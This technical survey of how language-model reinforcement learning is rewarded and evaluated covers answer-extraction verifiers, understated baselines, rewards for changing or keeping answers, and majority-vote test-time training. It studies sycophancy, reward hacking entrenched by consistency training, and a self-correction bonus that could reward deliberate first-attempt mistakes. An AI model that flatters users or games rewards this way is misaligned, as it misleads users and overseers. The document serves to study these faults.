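The fall under Math-Verify is also mostly due to format. Without a box or other mathematical markup, the library recognised an answer after "Answer:" only if it was a number or an arithmetic expression. It missed names such as "Evelyn", option letters and some fractions. The group added a second pass that puts the text after "Answer:" into a box and runs Math-Verify again. This recovered 129 of Qwen3-8B's 4,000 responses and 219 of Qwen3-14B's, raising their scores after training to about 96.2% and 96.5%. It added at most 0.73 points to the scores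 before training. With the second pass included, training changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by less than a point and raised Qwen3-14B's by one or two points.

The reported improvement would also change if a paper used different verifiers for the baseline and the final score. With the fallback verifier for the baseline and Math-Verify for the final score, Qwen3-8B would appear to improve from 78.15% to 93.00%.

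Reinforcement learning makes such shifts likely, because the reward depends on the model putting its answer where the training verifier can extract it. If the benchmark uses the same format, the trained model has an advantage over the original. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) had to correct for this when comparing ProRL, a model trained partly on a set of checkable puzzles called Reasoning Gym, with the model it started from. ProRL's answers usually matched the format that the puzzles' verifier required, but the original model's often did not. The researchers clarified the prompts and extended the extraction rules to accept answers in boxes and other formats.

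A correction like this can shrink a gain considerably. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), training raised accuracy on 4,499 MATH problems by about 2.5 points when only boxed answers counted. When the verifier also accepted clearly stated answers without a box, the gain was about 1.25 points. Under both rules, the whole gain came from 668 problems on which the original model had not boxed an answer. The original model's responses to these problems all scored 0 under the strict rule, so accuracy on them could only rise. The 1.25-point gain could partly reflect shorter responses, since the lenient rule still gave no credit to an unboxed response that reached the 1,024-token limit.

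### Understated baselines

Answer extraction alone can substantially lower a model's baseline score, and a low baseline can make any training method look effective. Lambert and colleagues found that models often ignored the answer format used for MATH, even after seeing worked examples in the prompt. For Tülu 3's evaluation, they added two fallback extraction rules, one for another way of marking the answer and one that takes the text between the last two dollar signs. This sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. When Hugging Face replaced the parser on its public ranking with Math-Verify, the MATH scores of Qwen models more than doubled.

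In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official and standardised results for the same models. In most of the papers, the score before training was well below those results. In quite a few cases, even the score after training was lower than the original model's score under a better evaluation. They argue that better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could have produced the reported improvements without training.

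The study of random rewards mentioned earlier is one of the seven. It reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Training with random rewards raised the lower score by 21.4 points to about 70%, which would be a gain of only about 6 points over the higher one.

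However, that calculation takes the two scores from different evaluations. A better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, so the gain could remain. Testing both models under the same conditions would show whether it does, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual responses so that others can run this test.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did it for models that were already public, using one evaluation program with mathematical extraction and comparison. These are some of their results on MATH-500:

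| Starting model | Score before | Trained model | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 84.9% | Open-RS1 | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 84.9% | DeepScaleR | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 64.3% | Oat-Zero | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% | Open Reasoner Zero | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.3% | SimpleRL-Zoo | 12.0% |

Most of the reported gains over distilled models, which had already learned to write long solutions, disappeared, though DeepScaleR was an exception. The gains over base models, which had no instruction training, mostly held up. So understated baselines don't explain all the gains from reinforcement learning, though even those that held up may partly reflect learning the format. The smallest Qwen model's 3.3% is suspiciously low, given that the instruction-trained version of the same size scored 57.5%. A shared evaluation program can still understate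 the ability of a model that doesn't respond to its prompt as expected.

The verifier is only one reason published gains fail to replicate. In these researchers' experiments, scores varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, mainly on AIME and another small benchmark.

### Reporting format as a separate skill

A strict score is still useful because it also measures whether a model states its answer in the requested form. If a company's software reads the "Answer:" line, a model that puts the right number in a box instead has failed at the task. On this view, learning the requested format is a real improvement, and a verifier that accepts every format can't detect it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, openly applies a strict rule and publishes its prompt in *MATH Level 5*. The model must end with a line beginning "ANSWER:" and needn't use a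 box. A response without that line earns no points.

A single score that mixes strict and lenient rules is harder to defend. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* that they had published such scores. Their ranking used the boxed option letter if there was one and otherwise searched the text for a letter, so it marked models more leniently the less often they used the box. One model that boxed 6% of its answers ranked two places above another that boxed 95%. When the team switched to accepting only boxed answers, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than 10 points. The ranking now shows the strict and lenient scores side by side.

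Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model tuned for Taiwan, shows why both strict and lenient scores are needed. It boxed only 32.2% of its answers to exam questions and scored 16.5% under the strict rule and 47.9% under the lenient one. Dividing 16.5 by 32.2 gives an accuracy of about 51% among boxed answers. The paper's caption describes 16.5% as the accuracy among boxed answers, but that would be below the 25% expected from guessing and doesn't fit the lenient score. The lenient score partly reflects chance, because a stray letter is right about a quarter of the time.

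The same division can separate the two parts of a gain. Let f be the share of responses in the required format and a the accuracy among them, so that the strict score is fa. With 0 for before training and 1 for after, the change is

$$f_1 a_1 - f_0 a_0 = (f_1 - f_0)\,a_1 + f_0\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

The first term is the gain from format and the second is the gain from accuracy. In the small Qwen2.5 experiment, 14.3 points of the 17-point gain come from format and 2.7 from accuracy by this formula. The earlier estimate, that two thirds of the gain came from format, used a₀ in the first term, which requires f₁ in the second. Both versions are valid, so a report should state which one it uses.

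Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, splits gains in the same way, but looks at finishing before the token limit instead of format. The study compared 20 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in scores. For 16 of the models, the original model finished at least 93% of its responses to physics problems within the token limit used in training. At that limit, better accuracy among finished responses added an average of 3.2 points in physics, while finishing added only 0.2. Reinforcement learning had therefore made these models more accurate as well as better at finishing.

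Such a split can understate the gain in accuracy. If the original model finishes only the easy problems and the trained model also finishes hard ones, the trained model may be less accurate on finished responses even if it has improved on every problem. Yang therefore also compares the models on problems that both finish. The same check works for format.

### What to report

Jo and colleagues suggest that undocumented extraction rules may explain why other researchers can't reproduce some published scores. A complete entry for one of the Qwen3 scores might contain the following:

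| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | full text, including the request for an "Answer:" line |
| Sampling | temperature 0.6, eight responses per problem, 30,000-token limit |
| Extraction | Math-Verify's default rules, then the "Answer:" line; accept if either answer matches |
| Comparison | symbolic, with the numerical precision stated |
| Version | library version and any changed settings |
| Missing answers | share with no answer found and share that reached the limit, before and after training |
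| Rows | same verifier for every model and checkpoint |

The prompt needs to be exact because a single character can affect the score. Huang, Chen and colleagues first illustrated the answer format with 甲, a Chinese character used for labelling options. Mistral-Large copied it by answering with Chinese labels instead of A to D, which put it last among the tested models at 58.2%. When the team rewrote the prompt without the example, the model scored 83.9% and came first. Another model lost only 17 of its 60,389 responses to the original prompt, so the fault changed the ranking instead of lowering every score equally. The team now treats an unusual rate of missing answers as a sign of a measurement fault.

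That rate should distinguish unreadable answers from unfinished ones. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens on GSM8K, 59.2% of responses reached the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, almost every response finished and accuracy was 93.18%.

Gupta and Joshi recommend naming the verifier used for evaluation separately from the one used in training, and measuring its false positives and false negatives on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. Verma recommends saving the raw responses before extraction and reading a sample of those marked right, wrong and unreadable. Anyone can then mark the saved responses again when a better verifier appears.

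Using the same verifier for every row prevents errors like the false gain from 78.15% to 93.00%, but it isn't enough. The "Answer:" verifier marked Qwen3-8B both before and after training and still showed a gain of 66 points. Reporting a strict score, a lenient score and the share of missing answers for each row would have shown that most of that gain came from a change in where the model wrote its answer.

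## Rewarding a change of answer

The rewards described so far each depend on a single response. But a developer may want a model to correct its answer after a critique, or to keep its answer when a user hints at a wrong one. The reward must then depend on whether the answer changed between two responses.

Two long chains of thought almost always differ in wording, so the program should compare the choices:

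$$F = \mathbf{1}\{D(y_1) \ne D(y_2)\}$$

Here y₁ is the response before the hint or critique, y₂ is the response after it, and F is 1 if the choice flipped. The program should count pairs with an unreadable answer separately. Otherwise, a hint that only makes the model run out of tokens would be counted as changing its answer.

### Corrections and harmful changes

Computing F doesn't require an answer key, which makes it tempting as a reward. But a flip can help or harm. Let b be the share of questions on which a wrong answer becomes right, and h the share on which a right answer becomes wrong. Questions answered correctly both times count equally in both accuracies, so they cancel, leaving

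$$\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = b - h$$

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* to explain why rewarding every flip fails. Doing so rewards b + h, although h lowers accuracy. With more than two possible answers, it also rewards switches from one wrong answer to another.

CF-Evolve uses a language model in three roles. A proposer writes a counterfactual, a version of the case with some evidence or its explanation changed. A verifier checks that the counterfactual is plausible. A solver then reads it and answers the original question again. Only the proposer learns, and in an early version of the system it earned a reward whenever the solver's answer changed. Corrections and harmful changes earned the same reward, and their effects on accuracy cancelled out.

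Two pilot cases illustrate the problem. Both concern hospital patients who survived. For one patient, the solver put the probability of death at 0.637. After it read a counterfactual with a diastolic blood pressure of 70 instead of 52, the probability fell to 0.148, which corrected the prediction. For the other patient, the solver started at 0.029, which was right. A counterfactual with a blood pressure of 60 instead of 49 raised this to 0.593 and made the prediction wrong. A reward for flips treats the two cases alike. (They are only illustrations, and don't show how often each kind of flip occurred in training.)

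The replacement reward uses the answer key. It is positive when the solver corrects a wrong answer or keeps a right one, and negative when the final answer is wrong. Smaller terms reward plausible counterfactuals and higher probability on the right answer. If the final answer is wrong, these terms can lower the reward but not raise it, so a plausible counterfactual that misleads the solver is never rewarded.

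Han and colleagues also trained proposers on worked examples, without a flip reward, and tested them on 138 multiple-choice diagnosis questions. The solver initially got 48 right:

| Training examples | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong | All flips | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36 | 7 | 6 | 49 | 77 |
| 533 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 37 | 84 |

Ranking the proposers by flips would favour the one trained on 400 examples, which changed more answers but left fewer correct. The table covers one run per training set size. Two other runs with the full set of examples produced one and two harmful changes, so the zero harmful changes in the table are partly luck.

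The net gain in accuracy can also obscure how many correct answers the revision made wrong. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the revision may have corrected 10% of all answers and made none wrong, or corrected 30% and made 20% wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the answers to each question before and after revision.

Whether revision helps also depends on how accurate the model was before revising. Suppose a critique fixes half of a model's wrong answers and overturns a tenth of its right ones. At 70% accuracy, it fixes 15% of all answers and overturns 7%, a gain of 8 points. At 90%, it fixes 5% and overturns 9%, a loss of 4 points.

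### Paying for improvement between attempts

An earlier method, SCoRe, trains a model to correct itself without outside feedback. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model solve a problem, told it that there might be an error without revealing whether its answer was right, and asked for a second attempt. Before this training, revising lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems from 52.6% to 41.4%.

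Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer raised the accuracy of both answers but did not increase the difference between them. The model learned to answer as well as it could the first time and then rarely change its answer, which earns as much reward on the training questions as correcting a mistake.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first trains the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward,

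$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. The table compares this with a reward for any flip:

| First answer to second | Any flip | SCoRe, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 + α |
| Right to right | 0 | 1 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | −α |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 1 | 0 |

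After training, the second attempt was better than the first:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The effect of revising improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Of those points, 14.4 come from fewer harmful changes and only 1.2 from more corrections. This split slightly understates the improvement in corrections, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, while the original model fixed just under 10%.

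Without the bonus, the gain between attempts was 2.6 points instead of 4.4. The final accuracies differ by nine problems out of 500, so this is modest evidence that the bonus helps.

The bonus could also reward deliberate mistakes. Summed over both attempts, two right answers earn 2, while a mistake followed by a correction earns 1 + α. The second total is higher when α is above 1, the setting Kumar and colleagues recommend. Their experiment showed no sign of deliberate mistakes, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

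The bonus may have no effect in GRPO. If all the second attempts in a group follow the same first answer, r₁ is the same for each of them, and the reward is (1 + α)r₂ minus a constant. GRPO's normalisation removes both the constant and the factor 1 + α. The bonus therefore matters only if the group contains both right and wrong first answers. SCoRe used REINFORCE, which keeps the factor.

Later methods separate the kinds of change more explicitly. *ReCrit* (2026) gives a separate weight to each of the four combinations of right and wrong before and after the change. Correcting a wrong answer gets the largest reward, keeping a right answer gets a smaller one, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one gets the largest penalty. *SVR* (2026), which trains over several rounds of revision, adds 0.3 to the reward for keeping a right answer and subtracts 0.5 for losing one. It counts an unreadable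 answer as wrong, so a model that repeats the right answer in an unreadable format gets the same penalty as one that abandons it.

*ScRPO* (2025) returns to a plain reward for a correct final answer, but applies the update only to the text in which the model analyses its error. All its correction exercises start from a wrong answer, so the model can't learn from them when to leave a correct answer unchanged. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists two more successors, S²R and ReVISE, which also train the model to check answers.

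### Penalising changes under irrelevant cues

Sometimes a model should keep its answer. A model is sycophantic if it adopts a user's opinion even when the opinion is wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of training a model to ignore such opinions. Both start with a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and a wrapped prompt that adds a remark like "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

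Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) collects the model's response to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt. This is supervised training on text, so the model learns to copy the wording of its clean response as well as the choice. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those from the clean prompt, over the words shared at the end of both prompts.

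Neither method needs an answer key. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, less likely to pick a wrong option suggested by the user, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on the ordinary MMLU questions. However, every suggestion in the test was wrong, so ignoring the user could only help. A model that ignores users' suggestions will also fail to correct a real mistake when a user points it out. Developers therefore need to decide which cues are irrelevant before they penalise changes of answer.

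In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many training goals have this form. They define a function that scores a set of responses together, for instance giving 0 if two answers agree and −1 if they don't. Such a score needs a separate term for correctness, because a model that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent.

Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven consistency methods. These are the average changes in the rate of misbehaviour for BCT and ACT:

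| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Sycophancy clearly rose with ACT, where the rate fell in only 2 of 20 runs. With BCT it fell in 7 of 20, so the apparent rise could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier success to the starting model. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models whose responses to clean prompts were usually sound, so copying those responses spread good behaviour. The deliberately sycophantic models often misbehaved on clean prompts too, and training copied that misbehaviour. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the example of a clean prompt in their paper contains no opinion for the model to agree with. In a separate comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base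 versions and had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned ones. The risk therefore seems greatest when developers apply consistency training before other safety training.

### False flips

Any reward or penalty for flips depends on detecting them correctly, and small reading errors add up across a pair. Suppose a model's answer really changes in 5% of pairs, and the verifier misreads 3% of the answers on each side at random. In a pair with no real change, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. If a misreading never makes two answers match by accident, the apparent flip rate is

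$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.059 = 0.106$$

So 10.6% of pairs appear to flip, and more than half of these flips are misreadings.

Random sampling can also produce many changes of answer. If a model picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, two responses to the same prompt disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. An experimenter who adds a meaningless hint and compares one response with the hint to one without it would see a flip rate of 32% and might blame the hint.

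The remedy starts with a no-change baseline, which is the flip rate between two responses to the same prompt. In the misreading example, with a model that otherwise always repeats its answer, the baseline m is 5.9%. If a is the apparent flip rate, the true rate is

$$t = \frac{a - m}{1 - m} = \frac{0.106 - 0.059}{0.941} = 0.05$$

This correction assumes that misreadings are equally common under both prompts. It fails if, for example, the hint makes the model answer in a sentence that the parser can't read.

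For a model that varies its answers, let p_c and q_c be the probabilities of choice c without and with the hint. The flip rate between the prompts is 1 − Σp_c q_c. The baselines are 1 − Σp_c² and 1 − Σq_c². Subtracting the average baseline from the flip rate leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$$

which is zero only if the hint has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose a hint lowers the probability of A from 80% to 50%. The raw flip rate is 50%, the baselines are 32% and 50%, and the excess is 9 points.

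Because the differences are squared, the excess looks small even when the hint matters. It is clearer to sample each prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears, which here shows a shift of 30 points. With n responses to each prompt, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{n}}$$

where p and q are now the two probabilities of A. For an answer that appears half the time under both prompts, the standard error is 71 points with one response each, 22 points with ten and 13 points with thirty. GRPO already samples several responses per prompt, so a training program could base its reward on these shares without much extra work.

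#### Testing what caused an answer

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use repeated sampling to find out why models behave as they do. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. The evaluation set uses 30 responses per prompt. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes the rate by at most 15. The set excludes edits between these limits.

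In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the inputs to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. That drop of 83 percentage points is far too large to be sampling noise, so the original names caused most of the mistakes.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on questions with planted hints, which they had not seen in training. After training on data about each other, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own, so the improvement doesn't show that a model can inspect its own workings.

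#### Rewordings that change the question

A model should be expected to give the same answer to a reworded question only if the rewording preserves the question's meaning. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, both in their original wording and in rewordings such as 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0. All nine models were right about 43 of the theorems in the original wording. At least one rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9% of these theorems and DeepSeek V3's on 4.7%.

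Each theorem had about six rewordings, and it counted as a failure if the model failed on any one of them. If failures were independent, Claude Haiku's 41.9% would mean a failure rate of only about 9% per rewording. Every statement in the set was true, so a model that always answered "true" would never change its answer and would get full marks.

Faulty rewordings caused some of the flips. Thomas and Thomas looked for rewordings that most models failed after getting the original right, since a shared failure suggests that the meaning has changed. They checked 15 machine-written rewordings of one kind and found that 7 were faulty. In MathCheck, an existing benchmark, they found 4 faulty rewordings in 129 groups, and removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth. This test would also flag a valid rewording that most models find hard, so someone still has to read the flagged items.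 In training, penalising a model for flipping on a faulty rewording would teach it to ignore a real difference between two questions.

### Changes within one chain of thought

A model can also change its answer several times within a response. Datta and colleagues tracked this by making the model answer before it began reasoning and again after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions. When it did, it wrote an average of about 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last change.

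Many switches lasted only a sentence or two, so Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. Suppose the forced answers to the baker question are 96, 96, 39, 96, 39, 39, 39. With k = 2, the smoothed sequence is 96, 96, 96, 96, 96, 39, 39, which has one switch instead of three. The rule depends only on the answers so far, so a program can apply it while the model is still writing.

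These are the results for Qwen3-4B by type of task:

| Task | Questions with a switch, raw | Questions with a switch, smoothed | Switches per question, raw | Switches per question, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Numeric answer | 80.6% | 76.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choice of tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

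The headline figures seem to describe the smoothed answers. When tasks are weighted by their number of questions, the share with a switch is 31% for smoothed answers and 37% for unsmoothed ones. When the four tasks are weighted equally, the average number of tokens after the last switch is about 756 for smoothed answers and 549 for unsmoothed ones.

The overall average also hides large differences between tasks. The model almost always chose its tool before reasoning, but its numeric answer usually changed during reasoning. The study may understate numeric changes because it recorded only one token of each forced answer. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the study would miss a change from 39 to 37.

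If a model's answer settles early and stays the same, a program may be able to stop the reasoning sooner. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to decide when to stop, which saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. To find out whether reasoning helped, one would have to compare the first and last forced answers with the key and count corrections and harmful changes separately, because the number of switches doesn't show this.

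### Different failures with the same flip

Even a real, harmful flip can have different causes. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* separates flips in which the reasoning also reached a wrong conclusion from those in which only the final answer did. The experiment challenged Qwen3-32B up to eight times on general-knowledge questions without giving it new evidence. The table combines the reported flip rates with the share of first flips in which the reasoning was still right:

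| Reasoning mode | Right answers that later flipped | Flipped with correct reasoning | Flipped without correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Off | 30.1% | 3.9% | 26.2% |

The breakdown shows that the reasoning mode prevents most flips in which the chain of thought is also wrong, but not those in which a correct chain of thought precedes a wrong answer. The flip rate alone doesn't separate the two kinds, and shows only that the reasoning mode makes the model more resistant to pressure.

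Regenerating the final answer to match the reasoning lowered overall accuracy on these questions by 2.6 points, correcting 13% of the answers it was applied to and harming 56%. The reasoning written under pressure mentioned both the right option and the one the user was pushing, and the regenerated answer was often the user's. A penalty on flips would give all these failures the same negative reward, although some need better reasoning and others already have correct reasoning and need a final answer that follows from it.

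## Rewards without an answer key or without extraction

Most of the rewards described so far compare an extracted answer with a reference answer. Some methods use only one of the two. Test-time reinforcement learning has no reference answer, so it uses the model's most common answer instead. VeriFree and RLPR have a reference answer but don't extract the model's answer. They insert the reference answer after the model's reasoning and base the reward on the probability the model assigns to it.

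### Voting for the reference answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without using its answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label. Responses whose answer matches the label earn 1 and the others earn 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the responses.

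This makes normalisation more important than it is with an answer key. Suppose the right answer is one half, and ten responses end as follows:

| Final answer | Responses | Advantage, counting strings | Advantage, counting choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.65 | +1.22 |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | 2 | −0.65 | +1.22 |
| 2 | 3 | +1.53 | −0.82 |
| three other answers | 1 each | −0.65 | −0.82 |

If the program counts votes by exact string, 2 wins with three votes because the four votes for one half are written in different ways. One half wins if the program groups equivalent answers before counting. With an answer key of 0.5, comparing strings would wrongly reject two right answers, but it would never reward 2. In a vote, the same fault rewards the wrong answer and penalises all four right ones.

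The pseudo-code in *TTRL* counts extracted answers as they are, so any normalisation has to happen inside the extraction function. The pseudo-code also has no special case for missing answers, so if extraction returns the same "no answer" value for every unreadable response, that value could win the vote.

Voting also needs a comparison rule that sorts answers into groups. A relative tolerance doesn't do this consistently, so the winner can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. Math-Verify has a similar problem with intervals and inequalities, because its result depends on which answer is treated as the reference, and a vote has no reference answer.

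### Wrong labels and right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority label was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those a correct answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong answer differs from a wrong label and so still gets the correct reward of 0.

If the label is wrong, only two kinds of response get the wrong reward: those that match the label and those that are right. Let v_m and v_c be their shares of the responses. Then

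$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - v_m - v_c$$

Every reward is right when the label is right, so the two reported figures imply that v_m and v_c together averaged about 13% on questions with a wrong label, since 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 is about 0.92. The model's answers were widely scattered, and the most common one made up only 16.6% of them.

Answers can scatter only when many are possible. On a yes-or-no question with a wrong label, every response is either correct or matches the label, so every reward is wrong. This may be one reason TTRL gained little on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, although those questions also require knowledge that voting can't supply.

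The 92% reward accuracy also makes the training signal look better than it is. Most of the correct rewards are zeros for wrong answers, and GRPO uses only the differences within a group. On a question with a wrong label, every rewarded response is wrong and every right response gets 0. Youden's index J is then negative, and the update makes the most common wrong answer more likely. High reward accuracy can't explain any benefit from these questions, so the improvement must come from something else, such as questions with right labels or better answering habits.

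### Gains on small sets

These are some of the accuracies before and after training, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

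Each model trained on the questions it was later tested on, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. On MATH-500, its accuracy during training stayed close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the real answers.

Some of the gain probably comes from format. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, far above the 46.7% here. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored lower on the easiest questions (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%). Its responses to the easiest questions were also longer, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072, so the low score was probably due to a failure to stop rather than to poor mathematics. After training, those responses averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%.

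Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, measured the format effect directly. Their model also writes its own questions, and majority voting supplies the reward for answering them. On linear equations, this training raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 44.0% to 60.0%. Rewarding only the format raised it to 55.3%, which is most of that gain. On three-digit multiplication, voting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8%, while the format reward raised it only to 82.6%.

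In this system, split votes can also distort which questions the model learns to write. The model earns a reward for writing a question unless the answers all agree or all differ. If every response gives the answer one half, but in two different notations, a string comparison misclassifies a trivial question as suitably difficult.

### Collapse in long runs

A majority can be wrong because the program drew too few responses, or because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Drawing more responses fixes only the first problem. If a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding the popular wrong answer increases its share of the vote from round to round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels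 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some label errors cannot generally be found or corrected without outside supervision.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards based on voting and on the model's confidence. They argue that all of these rewards sharpen the preferences the model already has, which helps when its confident answers tend to be right and fails when they are wrong. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the model's starting point than on engineering choices. Small training sets avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

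According to Gupta and Joshi, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable of these set-ups. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, also while the reward rose. Without an answer key, a program can't detect this from the reward, because a wrong answer gets the full reward if every response agrees on it.

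Average accuracy can hide the early damage too. In one analysis of three models, it held steady or rose while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

A small amount of outside checking can help a great deal. One method accepts the majority answer only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms it. For one model, this method averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, against 35.56 for training with the real answers. In another study, obtaining labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

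### Grouping answers by meaning

Free-form answers can split a vote in far more ways than numerical answers can. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents EMPO, a method that sorts responses into groups with the same meaning and rewards each response with its group's share of the total. To group them, EMPO uses regular expressions for mathematics and can use a small language model for free text.

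On this definition, two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. As a birthplace, "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but not the other way round, so the two belong in separate groups.

A share keeps information that a vote discards. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticises majority voting for this loss. In the earlier example, the four responses that mean one half would each earn 0.4, those that say 2 would earn 0.3 and the rest 0.1. The GRPO advantages are +0.96, +0.16 and −1.44, so the popular wrong answer, 2, still gets a small positive advantage. If the program grouped responses by string, the advantage would be 0 for one half and +1.29 for 2, so a share needs normalisation as much as a vote does.

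EMPO trains only on questions where the model's answers vary moderately in meaning. This excludes questions on which the model is nearly guessing and those on which its answers already agree. Zhang and colleagues added this filter because a model could otherwise raise its reward by becoming confident in a common wrong answer. With the filter, EMPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%.

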